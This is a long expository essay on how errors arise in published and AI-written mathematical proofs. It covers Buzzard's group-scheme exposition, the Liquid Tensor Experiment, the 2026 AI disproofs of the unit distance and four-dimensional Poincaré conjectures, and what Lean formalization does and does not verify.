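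Buzzard described this case in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a 20 July post on his blog, Xena. He uploaded some classic papers on the subject to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and had them write an exposition of the theory together. He read through the PDF and gave it to Logos the day before the workshop. On the first day of the workshop, Logos told him that one of the exposition's claims was false and that they had an explicit counterexample.

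When Buzzard checked the PDF, he found an error in its description of a standard construction. He had missed it on his own reading. He corrected the text, and he called the episode a false alarm because the established theory was unaffected.

The false claim began as a sketched leaf. The models wrote it themselves while summarizing papers that many specialists had used and that were correct on this point. Readers could easily have mistaken it for a cited leaf, because people who recognize a standard construction tend to supply the correct definition from memory. Roby similarly misquoted his own theorem, which was correct in the original, and readers who knew the theorem could easily have seen the correct formula in place of the printed one.

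Buzzard was struck that the tool had proved the claim wrong, rather than just failing to verify the argument. If it had only got stuck, nobody could have told whether the claim was false, the explanation was too brief or the tool was too weak. A counterexample shows that the claim is false and what the author needs to change.

The false claim was not obfuscated, since an AI critic found a refutation within about a day and a human expert could confirm it. Buzzard's reading had still not been enough to catch the error, though he is a number theorist and unusually suspicious of informal proofs. If the project had accepted the claim as a Lean axiom based on his reading, the counterexample would have made the axioms inconsistent.

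Expert reading catches some errors of this kind. In his April slides, Buzzard described asking an AI to formalize the definition of Hilbert modular forms, which his proof of Fermat also needs. The first attempt was wrong, the second less wrong and the third nearly right, and he identified the faults himself. But he was looking for mistakes in one definition that he knew well, whereas with the group schemes he was reading a whole exposition, most of it presumably correct.

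Another counterexample settled a question that Alexander Grothendieck had asked about 60 years earlier. In an ordinary finite group with $n$ elements, the $n$th power of every element is the identity, and Grothendieck asked whether the same is true of finite flat group schemes. On 11 July, the day after the workshop ended, a colleague told Buzzard that OpenAI's model Sol had found a group scheme of order 4 for which this is false, and sent him a 12-page PDF. Buzzard refused to read AI-written informal mathematics and asked for a Lean proof instead. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line proof written by Fable.

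Buzzard needed less than five minutes to confirm that the file compiled, that its statement was the intended one and that it used only concepts already in Lean's library. Grothendieck's question was open, so no careful author would have cited a positive answer as a theorem. But an author who needed it as a lemma might have assumed a positive answer, since the statement holds for ordinary groups and Buzzard had once spent a week on the problem. The statement's negation turned out to have a short proof that a machine could find, whereas the negation of an obfuscated leaf has no such proof.

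### Errors in draft blueprints

The errors that LeanArchitect exposed in human-written blueprints were much less serious. Zhu and colleagues converted five existing projects, including Buzzard's Fermat blueprint, and compared the graph drawn from the Lean code with the one people had maintained by hand. Besides the missing arrows and incomplete status marks described earlier, they found nodes that no proof used. The blueprint for Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series, included one version of a formula for computing norms, but the Lean proof used a related version. Other nodes were already in Mathlib, but nobody had marked them that way.

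All of these errors concern which results a proof uses, and correcting them did not change any theorem. The person who wrote the blueprint had accepted each one, and automatic extraction of the graph revealed and fixed it. LeanArchitect found no false statements in the human-written graphs, but this is weak evidence that they contained none, because the tool compares arrows and status marks with the code and does not test whether an unproved node is true.

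The false nodes in the AI-written draft for the multivariable Taylor theorem were more serious. The lemmas concerned functions on a closed interval, where only one side of each endpoint matters. But they used Lean's ordinary derivative, `deriv`, which by convention equals 0 where no two-sided derivative exists. For example, a function that equals $x$ between 0 and 1 and 0 everywhere else has slope 1 at the left endpoint within the interval, but `deriv` gives 0 there. Lean has a separate operation, `derivWithin`, for the one-sided case.

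A mathematician reading "the derivative of $f$ on $[a,b]$" would have assumed the correct meaning. The second AI system, Aristotle, could not prove the affected lemmas and returned only a list of unsolved nodes, so a person had to work out that the statements were at fault. In the group scheme case, Logos's counterexample had already shown that the statement was at fault.

### A proof its own author doubted

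The Liquid Tensor Experiment, unlike most formalizations, set out to check a theorem that its author was not completely sure of. In 2020 the Fields medalist Peter Scholze challenged the formalization community to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen as part of their attempt to rebuild analysis on new algebraic foundations. Scholze had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof, and said he had "some small lingering doubts". According to a presentation by Lean's developers, a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections, and simplified it without fully understanding it.

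Scholze described the most troublesome correction in a June 2021 progress report. The proof measures the sizes of elements in various spaces. In some of these spaces, an element is a whole class of objects, and its size is the greatest lower bound of the sizes of its members. There may be no member of exactly that size. For example, a class might have members of size 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on, but none of size exactly 1. The written argument implicitly relied on a better-behaved notion of size, so some familiar results did not carry over as expected.

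The problem made Scholze nervous for a day. The team soon resolved it with very minor changes, and the theorem still held. But he thought that someone checking the proof informally would probably have missed the problem, and called it exactly the kind of oversight that had led him to ask for a formal proof.

This was a gap in a proof rather than a false theorem, and Lean was well suited to finding it because it requires a proof that a smallest member of a class exists before that member can be used. In prose, "choose a representative of minimal norm" reads like a routine instruction, so a referee could easily miss that the minimum might not exist. Even the author, who knew the argument best, had missed it.

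### An error that nobody could locate

Voevodsky, another Fields medalist, turned to formal proof after finding two errors in his own work, as he recounts in his 2014 essay *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*. Formalization did not reveal either error, but they show how long a false step can go unnoticed in an unformalized part of a proof.

The first false step was in a paper from the early 1990s on which Voevodsky had built part of his theory of motivic cohomology. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work. In 1999 and 2000 Voevodsky lectured on the material at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker and more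 complicated lemma, which was enough for all the applications, and published a corrected argument in 2006.

This case suggests that a cited leaf isn't safe just because many people have used it. The earlier calculation assumed that each use had a 10% chance of exposing an error, but the chance was apparently much smaller for Voevodsky's readers. They applied the lemma in places where the weaker version would also have worked, so their results were correct and gave them no reason to look further. Voevodsky concluded more generally that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

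His second error is closer to an obfuscated argument than any other case here. Around 1990 he and Kapranov published a theorem stating that strict ∞-groupoids, a kind of algebraic object, can represent every space up to continuous deformation. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the theorem was false, because these objects cannot represent even the ordinary sphere. But Simpson could not show where Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof went wrong.

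Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply, so mathematicians faced two informal arguments with opposite conclusions and could not tell which contained the mistake. The doubt kept other researchers from using the theorem, but nobody publicly challenged its authors. Voevodsky believed he and Kapranov were right until the autumn of 2013, fifteen years after Simpson's paper.

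Like the honest critic Barnes and Christiano describe, Simpson could not say where the flaw was, but he also had an argument against the conclusion itself. A formal version of that argument would probably have settled the dispute without anyone having to find the false step, provided it used the original paper's definition of the algebraic objects and both sides agreed that it did. Buzzard similarly accepted the answer to Grothendieck's question in five minutes, without reading the prose.

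| Case | What was wrong | Who had accepted it | What exposed it | The main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided powers | A misquoted isomorphism inside a proof | Roby and later users of his theorem | Translation into Lean | True, by another argument |
| Finite flat group schemes | A claim about a standard construction | Two AI models and Buzzard | A counterexample from Logos's tool | Established theory unaffected |
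| Multivariable Taylor theorem | Lemmas with the wrong derivative | The AI model that drafted them | Failed proofs, then human inspection | True, after restating the lemmas |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | An implicit assumption about sizes | Scholze and Clausen | Translation into Lean | True, with minor changes |
| Motivic cohomology | A key lemma, false as stated | Voevodsky and several seminars | Line-by-line checking for lectures | Applications survived with a weaker lemma |
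| Strict ∞-groupoids | The theorem itself | Kapranov and Voevodsky | An argument against the conclusion | False |

### How often published mathematics is wrong

Case reports cannot give an error rate, because that requires a sample chosen before anyone knew which results were wrong. The 50 *Annals* theorems that Browning and colleagues formalized come closest to such a sample. Seven of the 50 theorems (14%) were false as printed, but with so small a sample the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%.

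Those errors are in statements and are mostly trivial, and the rate of serious errors is clearly much lower. Even excluding the ten unresolved theorems, 40 successful Lean proofs out of 40 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. The ten may also be riskier than the rest, as leftover nodes tend to be.

Both figures matter to a project that cites results. The lower one applies to someone who wants to know whether the theorem its author intended is true, and the 14% applies to someone who copies the printed statement into Lean. Neither includes errors inside the proofs, like Roby's, which are harmless to anyone who cites only the theorem. An error can also affect the main theorem of a recent paper, as it did in the first version of the prover-estimator debate paper.

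Counts of corrections and withdrawals give a much lower figure, because they include only errors that somebody found and considered worth announcing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI has retracted three of the 722 mathematics papers it released in October (0.4%), all because of a sign error. Yet Liu's group found a nontrivial mistake in each of the eleven OpenAI preprints it reported on. The two sets of papers may differ, and both are AI-written. Still, the share of papers counted as containing an error can be near 0% or near 100%, depending on whether one counts retractions or every flaw that needs repair.

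Collections of known defects can at least show what kinds of error occur. Overclaims made up 31% of the *K2-Horizon* collection, which suggests that a substantial minority of the errors people find are errors in statements rather than gaps in proofs.

The largest body of literature formalized from end to end produced no reported substantive error. In August 2026 an internal Anthropic model formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working from thousands of pages of published mathematics and writing over 13.4 million lines of Lean. Buzzard, who had already been 99.9% sure of the proof, wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that as far as he could tell the formalization faithfully followed the early literature and "adds nothing" mathematically.

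The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is reassuring about the argument, but it does not verify every paper the argument cites. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had one AI agent compare selected parts of the source papers with the Lean code and a second agent challenge the first one's findings. None of the differences he investigated was a mathematical error in the papers or the code. But some intermediate results were narrower than the published ones, because the Lean version covered only Frey curves, the special curves that the proof needs. If a published lemma were true for Frey curves but false for some others, the formalization would have succeeded without revealing the error.

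A formalization can also miss an error in a published proof. Someone who formalized divided powers directly from Berthelot and Ogus's appendix would have obtained a correct proof without opening Roby's paper, and so would not have found the error in it. A successful formalization therefore shows that the theorem is true, but only comparing it with the sources can show whether the published proof was correct.

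Elsewhere in number theory, Buzzard suspects that parts of the current Langlands program, a large network of conjectures and theorems, rest on incomplete arguments. Some papers assume results that are "known to the experts", and he expects machines to show exactly what those assumptions are. Newer and more specialized work of this kind has had fewer readers than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a project that needs an obscure lemma is more likely to cite such work.

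The choice of what to formalize also makes the record look better than it should. In his April slides, Buzzard remarked that the formalization community had historically picked targets that looked impressive but were within reach of its tools. Such theorems tend to be famous, and other people have usually checked them. Selective publication adds to the bias. Suppose that 20 projects each discover a false step, 12 repair it and publish, and only two of the other eight publish anything. A reader would see the main theorem survive in 12 cases out of 14, or 86%, when the true figure is 60%. The people working on a failed project may not even know that they hit a false step, because they can't tell a false lemma from a very hard one unless somebody finds a counterexample.

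Small errors also go unrecorded, because authors rarely publish a list of their minor corrections, and errors caught before submission never reach the literature. The number caught before submission is probably growing. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) writes that more than a dozen people in his research community have verified their own papers in Lean since two of his joint papers were verified in early 2026. He uses verified results as checkpoints while a long paper is in progress, because a typical paper of over 100 pages in his area has five or six largely separate parts that must all fit together. A log of every statement such authors had to change would be a better source of error rates than any collection of finished projects.

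## The record of AI-written proofs in 2026: what was checked and what was assumed

AI-written proofs come closer to having such a log, because in 2026 their makers often released them with public code and a dated history of corrections. The most informative case is the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which went from prose to a conditional theorem to a full formalization in under six weeks, so it shows what each stage added.

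### The disproof of the unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid gives about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $c$. This exponent approaches 1 as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured an upper bound of $n^{1+o(1)}$ for every arrangement, where $o(1)$ is a term that tends to 0. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arbitrarily large sets with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ unit distances for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

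Nine mathematicians wrote a shorter version of the proof. As Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, present it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a number field, which is a number system made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions. Its whole-number elements, divided by a fixed denominator, form a lattice in a space with $f$ complex coordinates.
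2. Choose the field so that many lattice elements have absolute value 1 in every coordinate.
3. Take all the lattice points in a large region. Adding one of the special elements moves a point by exactly one unit in every coordinate. Keeping only one coordinate therefore gives a set of points in the plane with many unit distances.
4. Repeat this with fields of higher and higher degree, without letting the lattice become too sparse.

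The last step needs an infinite tower of fields with tightly controlled properties, and for this the proof cites two theorems from the 1960s. Let $G$ be the group of symmetries of the whole tower, $d$ the smallest number of elements that generate it, and $r$ the number of relations needed to define it. The first theorem, by Golod and Shafarevich, is that if $G$ is finite and nontrivial, then

$$d^2 < 4r.$$

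The second, by Shafarevich, bounds the number of relations by

$$r \le d + c,$$

where $c$ depends on the starting field and the primes involved. If $d$ is large enough compared with $c$, no finite group satisfies both, so the tower never stops. In the example that Alon and colleagues use, $d = 5$ and $r \le 6$. Since 25 is not less than 24, the tower is infinite.

The exact statement of the second theorem matters here. If the correct bound were $r \le 7$, a finite group would be possible, because 25 is less than 28. The unit distance theorem would still hold, because the left side grows quadratically in $d$. Allowing one more prime gives $d = 6$, and even with the weaker bound $r \le 8$, 36 is not less than 32. The proof can therefore be adjusted to correct for a small error in the literature, provided that somebody notices the error.

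### From testimony to a conditional theorem

OpenAI announced the result on 20 May, with testimonies from mathematicians who had received the proof early and checked it. Buzzard wrote on Xena that he knew many of them and trusted a few. No step of the proof had been formalized yet. The mathematicians had examined the new argument and accepted the theorems of Golod and Shafarevich on citation, as referees of an ordinary paper would.

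The published version by Alon and colleagues also differs somewhat from the model's proof. It needs only one prime with a special splitting property, where the model used many, and it builds the tower from extensions of degree 2 instead of degree 3. ChatGPT helped find one of its other citations, a bound on the class number. Misquoting that bound would probably have been harmless, since several standard bounds with different constants would also work.

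On 26 May the Fields medalist Mike Freedman, chief science officer of the company Logical Intelligence, emailed Buzzard that its system had formalized the entire paper. Buzzard looked and found, as he explained on Xena, that the company had formalized an implication: if the deep number theory is true, then so is the counterexample.

Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026), published two days later, gives the details. The company's prover began with about 30 outside theorems that it took on trust. It found some of them already proved in another Lean project, and by the end only two were left, in a proof of 33,087 lines. These were the two theorems about $d$ and $r$, in the form that the model's own proof needs. Write $A$ for the Golod–Shafarevich inequality, $B$ for Shafarevich's bound and $T$ for the unit distance theorem. The kernel had established

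$$A \wedge B \Rightarrow T.$$

The only errors reported in this work were in the Lean statements of the assumed theorems. Buzzard found them after the prover's first round, and the prover corrected them in the second. Logical Intelligence does not describe the errors, but one could easily occur in stating the Golod–Shafarevich inequality. The trivial group has no generators and no relations, so the inequality becomes $0 < 0$. A Lean version that did not require the group to be nontrivial would be false, and anyone could derive a contradiction from it.

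Logical Intelligence also ran Comparator, a tool that rechecks a proof with two independent kernels and confirms that it proves the stated theorem without hidden axioms. Comparator can't check whether an openly assumed theorem matches the textbook, so the company had mathematicians do that. The job was small because they only had to compare two short statements with their sources. This supports the earlier argument that a misquoted citation is much easier to find than a false step in a long proof, though one success isn't enough to estimate a detection rate.

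### A route without the deep theorem

In June a second disproof avoided the deep theorems. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had found a one-page argument that uses much simpler fields, made by adding $i$ and the square roots of certain primes to the rational numbers. The Lean library *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* contains a complete formalization, which a group of AI systems produced in one working day on 11 June. The formalization depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. It uses a substantial theorem about the distribution of primes, which another project had already proved in Lean.

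However, Alpöge's theorem is weaker. It says that for every constant $C$ there are arbitrarily large sets with more than

$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

unit distances. This refutes the conjecture that a single constant $C$ is enough for all $n$, which the library's documentation describes as Erdős's original 1946 version. It does not refute the bound $n^{1+o(1)}$, because for any fixed $C$ the extra term in the exponent still shrinks to zero. OpenAI's theorem, with its fixed $\varepsilon$, refutes both.

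Alpöge's route therefore removed the cited leaves by replacing the headline theorem with a weaker one. That is fine for a reader who wants the weaker theorem. But a reader who hears only that Lean has verified a disproof of "the unit distance conjecture", with no assumptions, could easily think the one-day formalization covers the stronger result.

### Closing the leaves

On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalization of the stronger theorem. He had steered the company's model Sol, which wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. By comparison, Mathlib has 2.3 million lines and took nine years to write. Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, lists the proof among the July submissions to Lean Eval, its public leaderboard of hard formalization problems.

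| Date in 2026 | What appeared | What it proves | What Lean had not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | A prose proof, with testimonies | At least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ unit distances | Everything |
| 28 May | 33,087 lines of Lean | The same, if two cited theorems hold | The two cited theorems |
| 11 June | A formalization of Alpöge's proof | More than $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$, for every $C$ | Nothing |
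| 26 June | About 1.2 million lines of Lean | At least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ unit distances | Nothing |

Alexeev's proof is about 36 times as long as Logical Intelligence's. The two systems write different code, so this is only a rough measure of how much work the last two leaves took, but they certainly took a lot. They rest on global class field theory, a body of early 20th-century number theory that still has no short proofs. When Buzzard helped run a summer school on formalizing class field theory in 2025, the global part seemed to him like a fantasy. A year later, his group had nearly finished the easier local part.

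Formally proving the two cited results did not change the theorem, and nobody reported an error in them. This was as expected, since mathematicians had used both for sixty years in coding theory, sphere packing and other fields. Someone who had given each result a 99.9% chance of being true would have gained only 0.2 percentage points of confidence that both were true from the extra million lines.

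Buzzard's review probably removed a larger risk than the full formalization did, with a tiny fraction of the resources, by exposing the errors in the Lean statements. The full formalization made that kind of review unnecessary because it assumes no theorems that could be misstated. It also produced Lean proofs of some hard theorems in class field theory, although Buzzard found the code quality uneven. Alexeev's proof confirms the conclusion, but because the projects were separate, it may not contain the exact versions of the two theorems that Logical Intelligence assumed.

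### Did the August and September proofs assume anything?

By August OpenAI was releasing Lean code along with its results. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, presents results on long-standing problems, including the construction of a non-sofic group (a group that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate) and new upper bounds on the density of sphere packings. The company writes that its model formalized each argument in Lean, but does not say whether any of the proofs assumes a published theorem.

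The technology consultancy noze inspected the code and reported in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) that the ten main files contain no `sorry`, no custom axioms and no use of `native_decide`, a command that hands part of the checking to compiled code outside the kernel. The project's metadata lists only the three standard axioms. Quartz (2026) also reports no `sorry`s. noze did find some in a separate folder, but they are deliberate because the folder contains challenge files for Comparator, which needs a statement of each theorem without its proof.

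These checks rule out `sorry`s and custom axioms, but someone has to read the final statements to rule out an explicit hypothesis. This is fairly easy because the metadata lists the names and files of the twelve main theorems, so a reader can check those statements instead of 249 pages. On the day of release, the metadata listed the review status as "agent-reviewed". An assumed theorem would be conspicuous in such a short list, so it seems unlikely that one went unnoticed for long, but neither OpenAI's announcement nor noze's inspection settles whether the statements contain one.

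The sphere packing result also builds on two earlier Lean projects, which the repository credits. The code can import proofs from those projects instead of only citing the theorems, as an ordinary paper would, so Lean can check these dependencies too.

Less is on record about the Navier–Stokes proof. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had shown that a smooth fluid, starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity in finite time. This is statement C in the official formulation of the Millennium Prize problem, which allows such a force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the Lean code is public and that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalize and verify the argument. The article does not list the axioms or hypotheses of the final theorem.

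The 17-hour formalization time is weak evidence of whether the code proves everything it uses. A short formalization could mean that the proof needs few outside results, that Lean's libraries already contained them, or that the code assumes them. Arguments about fluid equations often cite standard theorems on the existence and smoothness of solutions, so these are the hypotheses worth looking for first. Anyone with the code can check what it assumes by running `#print axioms` on the main theorem and reading the theorem's statement.

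### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, far more than mathematicians could read quickly. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, the company had fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. In its release notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

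Published counts of manuscripts with Lean code differ, partly because they measure different things. The lowest is in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI.

| Source of the count | Figure given | What it counts | As a share of 722 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xena, 12 November | Around 45% | Papers with some Lean code | 45%, or about 325 |
| Leech and colleagues, 10 October | 42% | Results with a complete Lean certificate | 42%, or about 303 |
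| Xena, 12 November | 290 | Theorems with Lean code | 40% |
| Quanta Magazine, 11 November | About a third | Results with formal proofs | 33%, or about 240 |

Buzzard gives both the 45% and the 290 in the same post on Xena, although 45% of the 722 manuscripts is about 325. One figure is probably for papers and the other for theorems, since the release contains almost two manuscripts per problem and several papers can share a main theorem and its code. "Around 45%" is also a rounded figure. The share of the 372 problems with code would be 78% only if each of the 290 theorems belonged to a different problem.

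More importantly, a manuscript can have Lean code without having a Lean proof of its main theorem. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems, the code does not even state the paper's main result. That leaves about 252, or 35% of the 722 manuscripts if each theorem counts as one manuscript. This may be how Quanta Magazine arrived at "about a third".

Buzzard's example is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960. The conjecture is that a number measuring how badly behaved a ring is at a point cannot decrease when passing to certain larger rings. The paper claims a proof for rings of every dimension and type. But the main theorem in the accompanying code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers an impressive result in its own right.

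In most of the proof graphs discussed so far, the kernel has checked the top of the graph and some leaves remain informal. The Lech paper instead has an unchecked theorem at the top and a checked result lower down. An axiom report on Corollary 5.4 could show no problems even though every step from there to the conjecture is unchecked. OpenAI never claimed that those steps had been checked. Buzzard's impression was that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete and included what it had.

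Even where the code appears to state the main theorem, someone still has to confirm that it does. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet checked this. In November, Buzzard noted that the necessary tests had still not been done for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect them to fail.

The first serious error, a mistake in a sign, came to light within a day and led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts on 7 October. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the mistake invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had been formalized. In a single proof graph covering all three papers, this would be one false sketched leaf with arrows to two other main theorems. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs,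 and Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal for research mathematics.

### One checked route to an exotic sphere

In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. A match can be continuous without being smooth. For example, the function $y = x^3$ matches the real line with itself continuously in both directions, but its inverse, the cube root, has no finite slope at zero. The line is still not a counterexample, because other functions match it with itself smoothly. A counterexample must match the sphere continuously but have no smooth match with it. Such a space is called an exotic sphere.

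OpenAI posted six papers, dated 4 December, and a Lean proof that at least one exotic four-dimensional sphere exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a public build report in which Lean accepted the proof with only the standard axioms and no admitted steps. The formal theorem is the negation of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

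The Lean proof and the lead paper use different arguments. The paper distinguishes its spheres from the ordinary one with an invariant derived from Khovanov homology, a theory first developed for knots. The Lean proof instead counts solutions to a set of equations for monopoles, objects from physics. According to OpenAI's release note, the formal theorem does not cover several other claims, including the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres and the exact value of a geometric quantity called the Yamabe invariant.

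| Claim | Status in early December |
|---|---|
| At least one exotic four-sphere exists | Proved in Lean by the monopole route |
| The Khovanov homology argument is also valid | Prose only |
| Infinitely many exotic four-spheres exist | Prose only |
| The exact value of the Yamabe invariant | Prose only |

The unformalized route uses "lasagna modules", which the mathematician Kim Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich, so she was well placed to judge it. In a blog post the day after the papers' date, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was excited to see the modules used this way. But there was no Lean proof of that approach, and she joked, "maybe it is nonsense!" She set up a repository with a blueprint and some initial Lean code, and invited people to direct their AI systems at the missing nodes. She also asked mathematicians who know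 the subject to correct the blueprint. The request is sensible after Buzzard's experience with the group schemes, since an error in a blueprint can survive an expert's reading.

When a result has already been proved one way, errors in a different proof of it are harder to expose. Simpson raised doubts about Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof by arguing against its conclusion. The main conclusion of the Khovanov argument is true, so a critic would have to find the false step itself or refute one of the more specific claims, such as the claim that a particular space is exotic.

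The Lean proof gives some indirect support to the Khovanov argument. Suppose a reader first gave the argument an 80% chance of being sound and thought an unsound argument would still reach a true conclusion half the time. Learning that the conclusion is true raises the 80% to about 89%. The support is weaker for the claim that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, because showing that one exists reveals little about how many there are.

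### Where the errors turned up

The errors whose location is known were in informal mathematics or in its translation into Lean. In the unit distance case, Buzzard found errors in the Lean statements of cited theorems, and the withdrawn October papers contained a false step in prose that nobody had formalized. Translation was also a weakness in a May paper from Meta, whose system was supposed to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks. Quanta Magazine describes the paper as riddled with errors.

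The published literature held up well by comparison. Quanta Magazine reported that the company Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages. All the errors were minor and correctable. That is about two errors per paper, but it isn't an error rate for the whole literature, because the count may leave out papers with no errors.

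Somebody located the error in each of these cases, so none of them is an obfuscated argument. For the same reason, a list of known errors, such as a proof-checking benchmark, cannot contain an obfuscated argument. The hundreds of unformalized manuscripts in OpenAI's October release could include one.

Papers with Lean code are probably much safer, but the three withdrawals are poor evidence for this. All three came from one sign error, so they amount to a single event. If about 55% of the manuscripts have no Lean code, a randomly placed error has a 55% chance of falling among them. Leech and colleagues also do not report how many of the 14 repaired proofs came with code.

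The unformalized papers could also have a higher error rate than the rest even if OpenAI had written and reviewed every manuscript with the same care, because a false theorem that is stated correctly in Lean cannot be proved there. Suppose that 3% of the 722 main theorems, or about 22, were false. If each of the roughly 252 theorems with a matching Lean statement counts as one manuscript, and if those statements are faithful and their proofs complete, all 22 false theorems would be among the other 470, an error rate of 4.7%.

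Subject matter could widen the gap. Lean's library covers some fields much better than others, so a paper may lack code because its basic objects do not yet exist in Lean. One of the withdrawn manuscripts was about Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties, a topic closely tied to the Hodge conjecture. Buzzard notes on Xena that just stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean recently took over 10,000 lines of new code. Proofs in such fields tend to be long and rely on specialized literature, which might make errors more common whether or not anyone tries to formalize them.

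Formalization can also remove errors before anyone outside the company sees them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a protocol for revising papers after publication, and the repository's history shows those revisions. If the kernel had exposed a false lemma in September and the model had repaired it, the correction would not appear in that history, which began later.

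## What full formalization still leaves to trust

Once the kernel has accepted every node of a proof graph, critics no longer have to look for a false step, but they still have to trust the headline statement, the definitions it uses and the software that checked the proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, an essay attacking OpenAI's October manuscripts, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) think this is fatal. Two of the three basic faults they find in automated proof-solving are specification (whether the formal statement is the right one) and regress (what checks the checker). Both problems are real, but for most theorems they are much smaller than the problem of an informal leaf. The main exceptions are theorems whose definitions run to thousands of lines.

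### True statements that say too little

On Xena, Buzzard gives a two-line Lean file that seems to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}, \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

The file compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Excluding only the all-zero case would not help, because $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$. A correct version must require $a$ and $b$ to be positive.

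Full formalization would expose this mistake. A false statement has no proof, so anyone who tried to finish the project would get stuck and eventually notice the zeros. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because it can be proved. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that formalizes "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying the kind of number. Lean defaults to natural numbers and rounds the division down, so the statement becomes 3/2 = 1, which is provable.

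An author can also misstate a theorem on purpose. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. A condition such as $(p + q) - n = 0$ looks like $p + q = n$, but the primes $p = q = 3$ satisfy it for every $n \ge 6$. All six kernels that Karazoupis tried accepted his proof, and correctly so, because the weakened statement is true. Testing the condition with $n = 20$ reveals the misstatement, since $p = q = 3$ satisfies it even though 3 + 3 is not 20.

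Accidental mismatches are fairly common. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes an AI system that formalized 494 items from 20 research papers, with no `sorry` left in any project. Four experts then compared the formal statements with the papers and found that 21 statements (4%), in seven papers, did not preserve the original meaning. The system could revise statements while proving them, which makes such errors more likely because restricting a theorem is an easy way to make it provable.

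The rate is probably higher for statements that nobody has proved. Browning and colleagues report that FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 Lean statements, had merged 511 fixes for faulty formalizations by October. That is about one fix for every seven statements, although some may have needed several.

Projects can look for these errors before they spend effort on proofs. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), an AI reviewer compares the original statement of each target theorem, its copy in the blueprint and its Lean version. The reviewer cannot edit any of them, and large-scale proving starts only after the reviewer finds no problems. *M2F* (2026) uses AI reviewers only to decide what to look at first, because they may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the statements. A human expert makes the final decision.

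Human experts also make mistakes when judging whether a formalization is faithful. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a test on 227 textbook statements, a majority of the human reviewers accepted at least three formalizations that Lean later showed to be unfaithful. A two-stage review that began with an AI model missed about one in six of the errors people had confirmed.

### When the definitions are long

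A formalization's main statement can be short and still depend on a lot of code. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib doesn't yet define some of the objects involved, such as the cycle class map. An error in any of those lines could change what the statement means.

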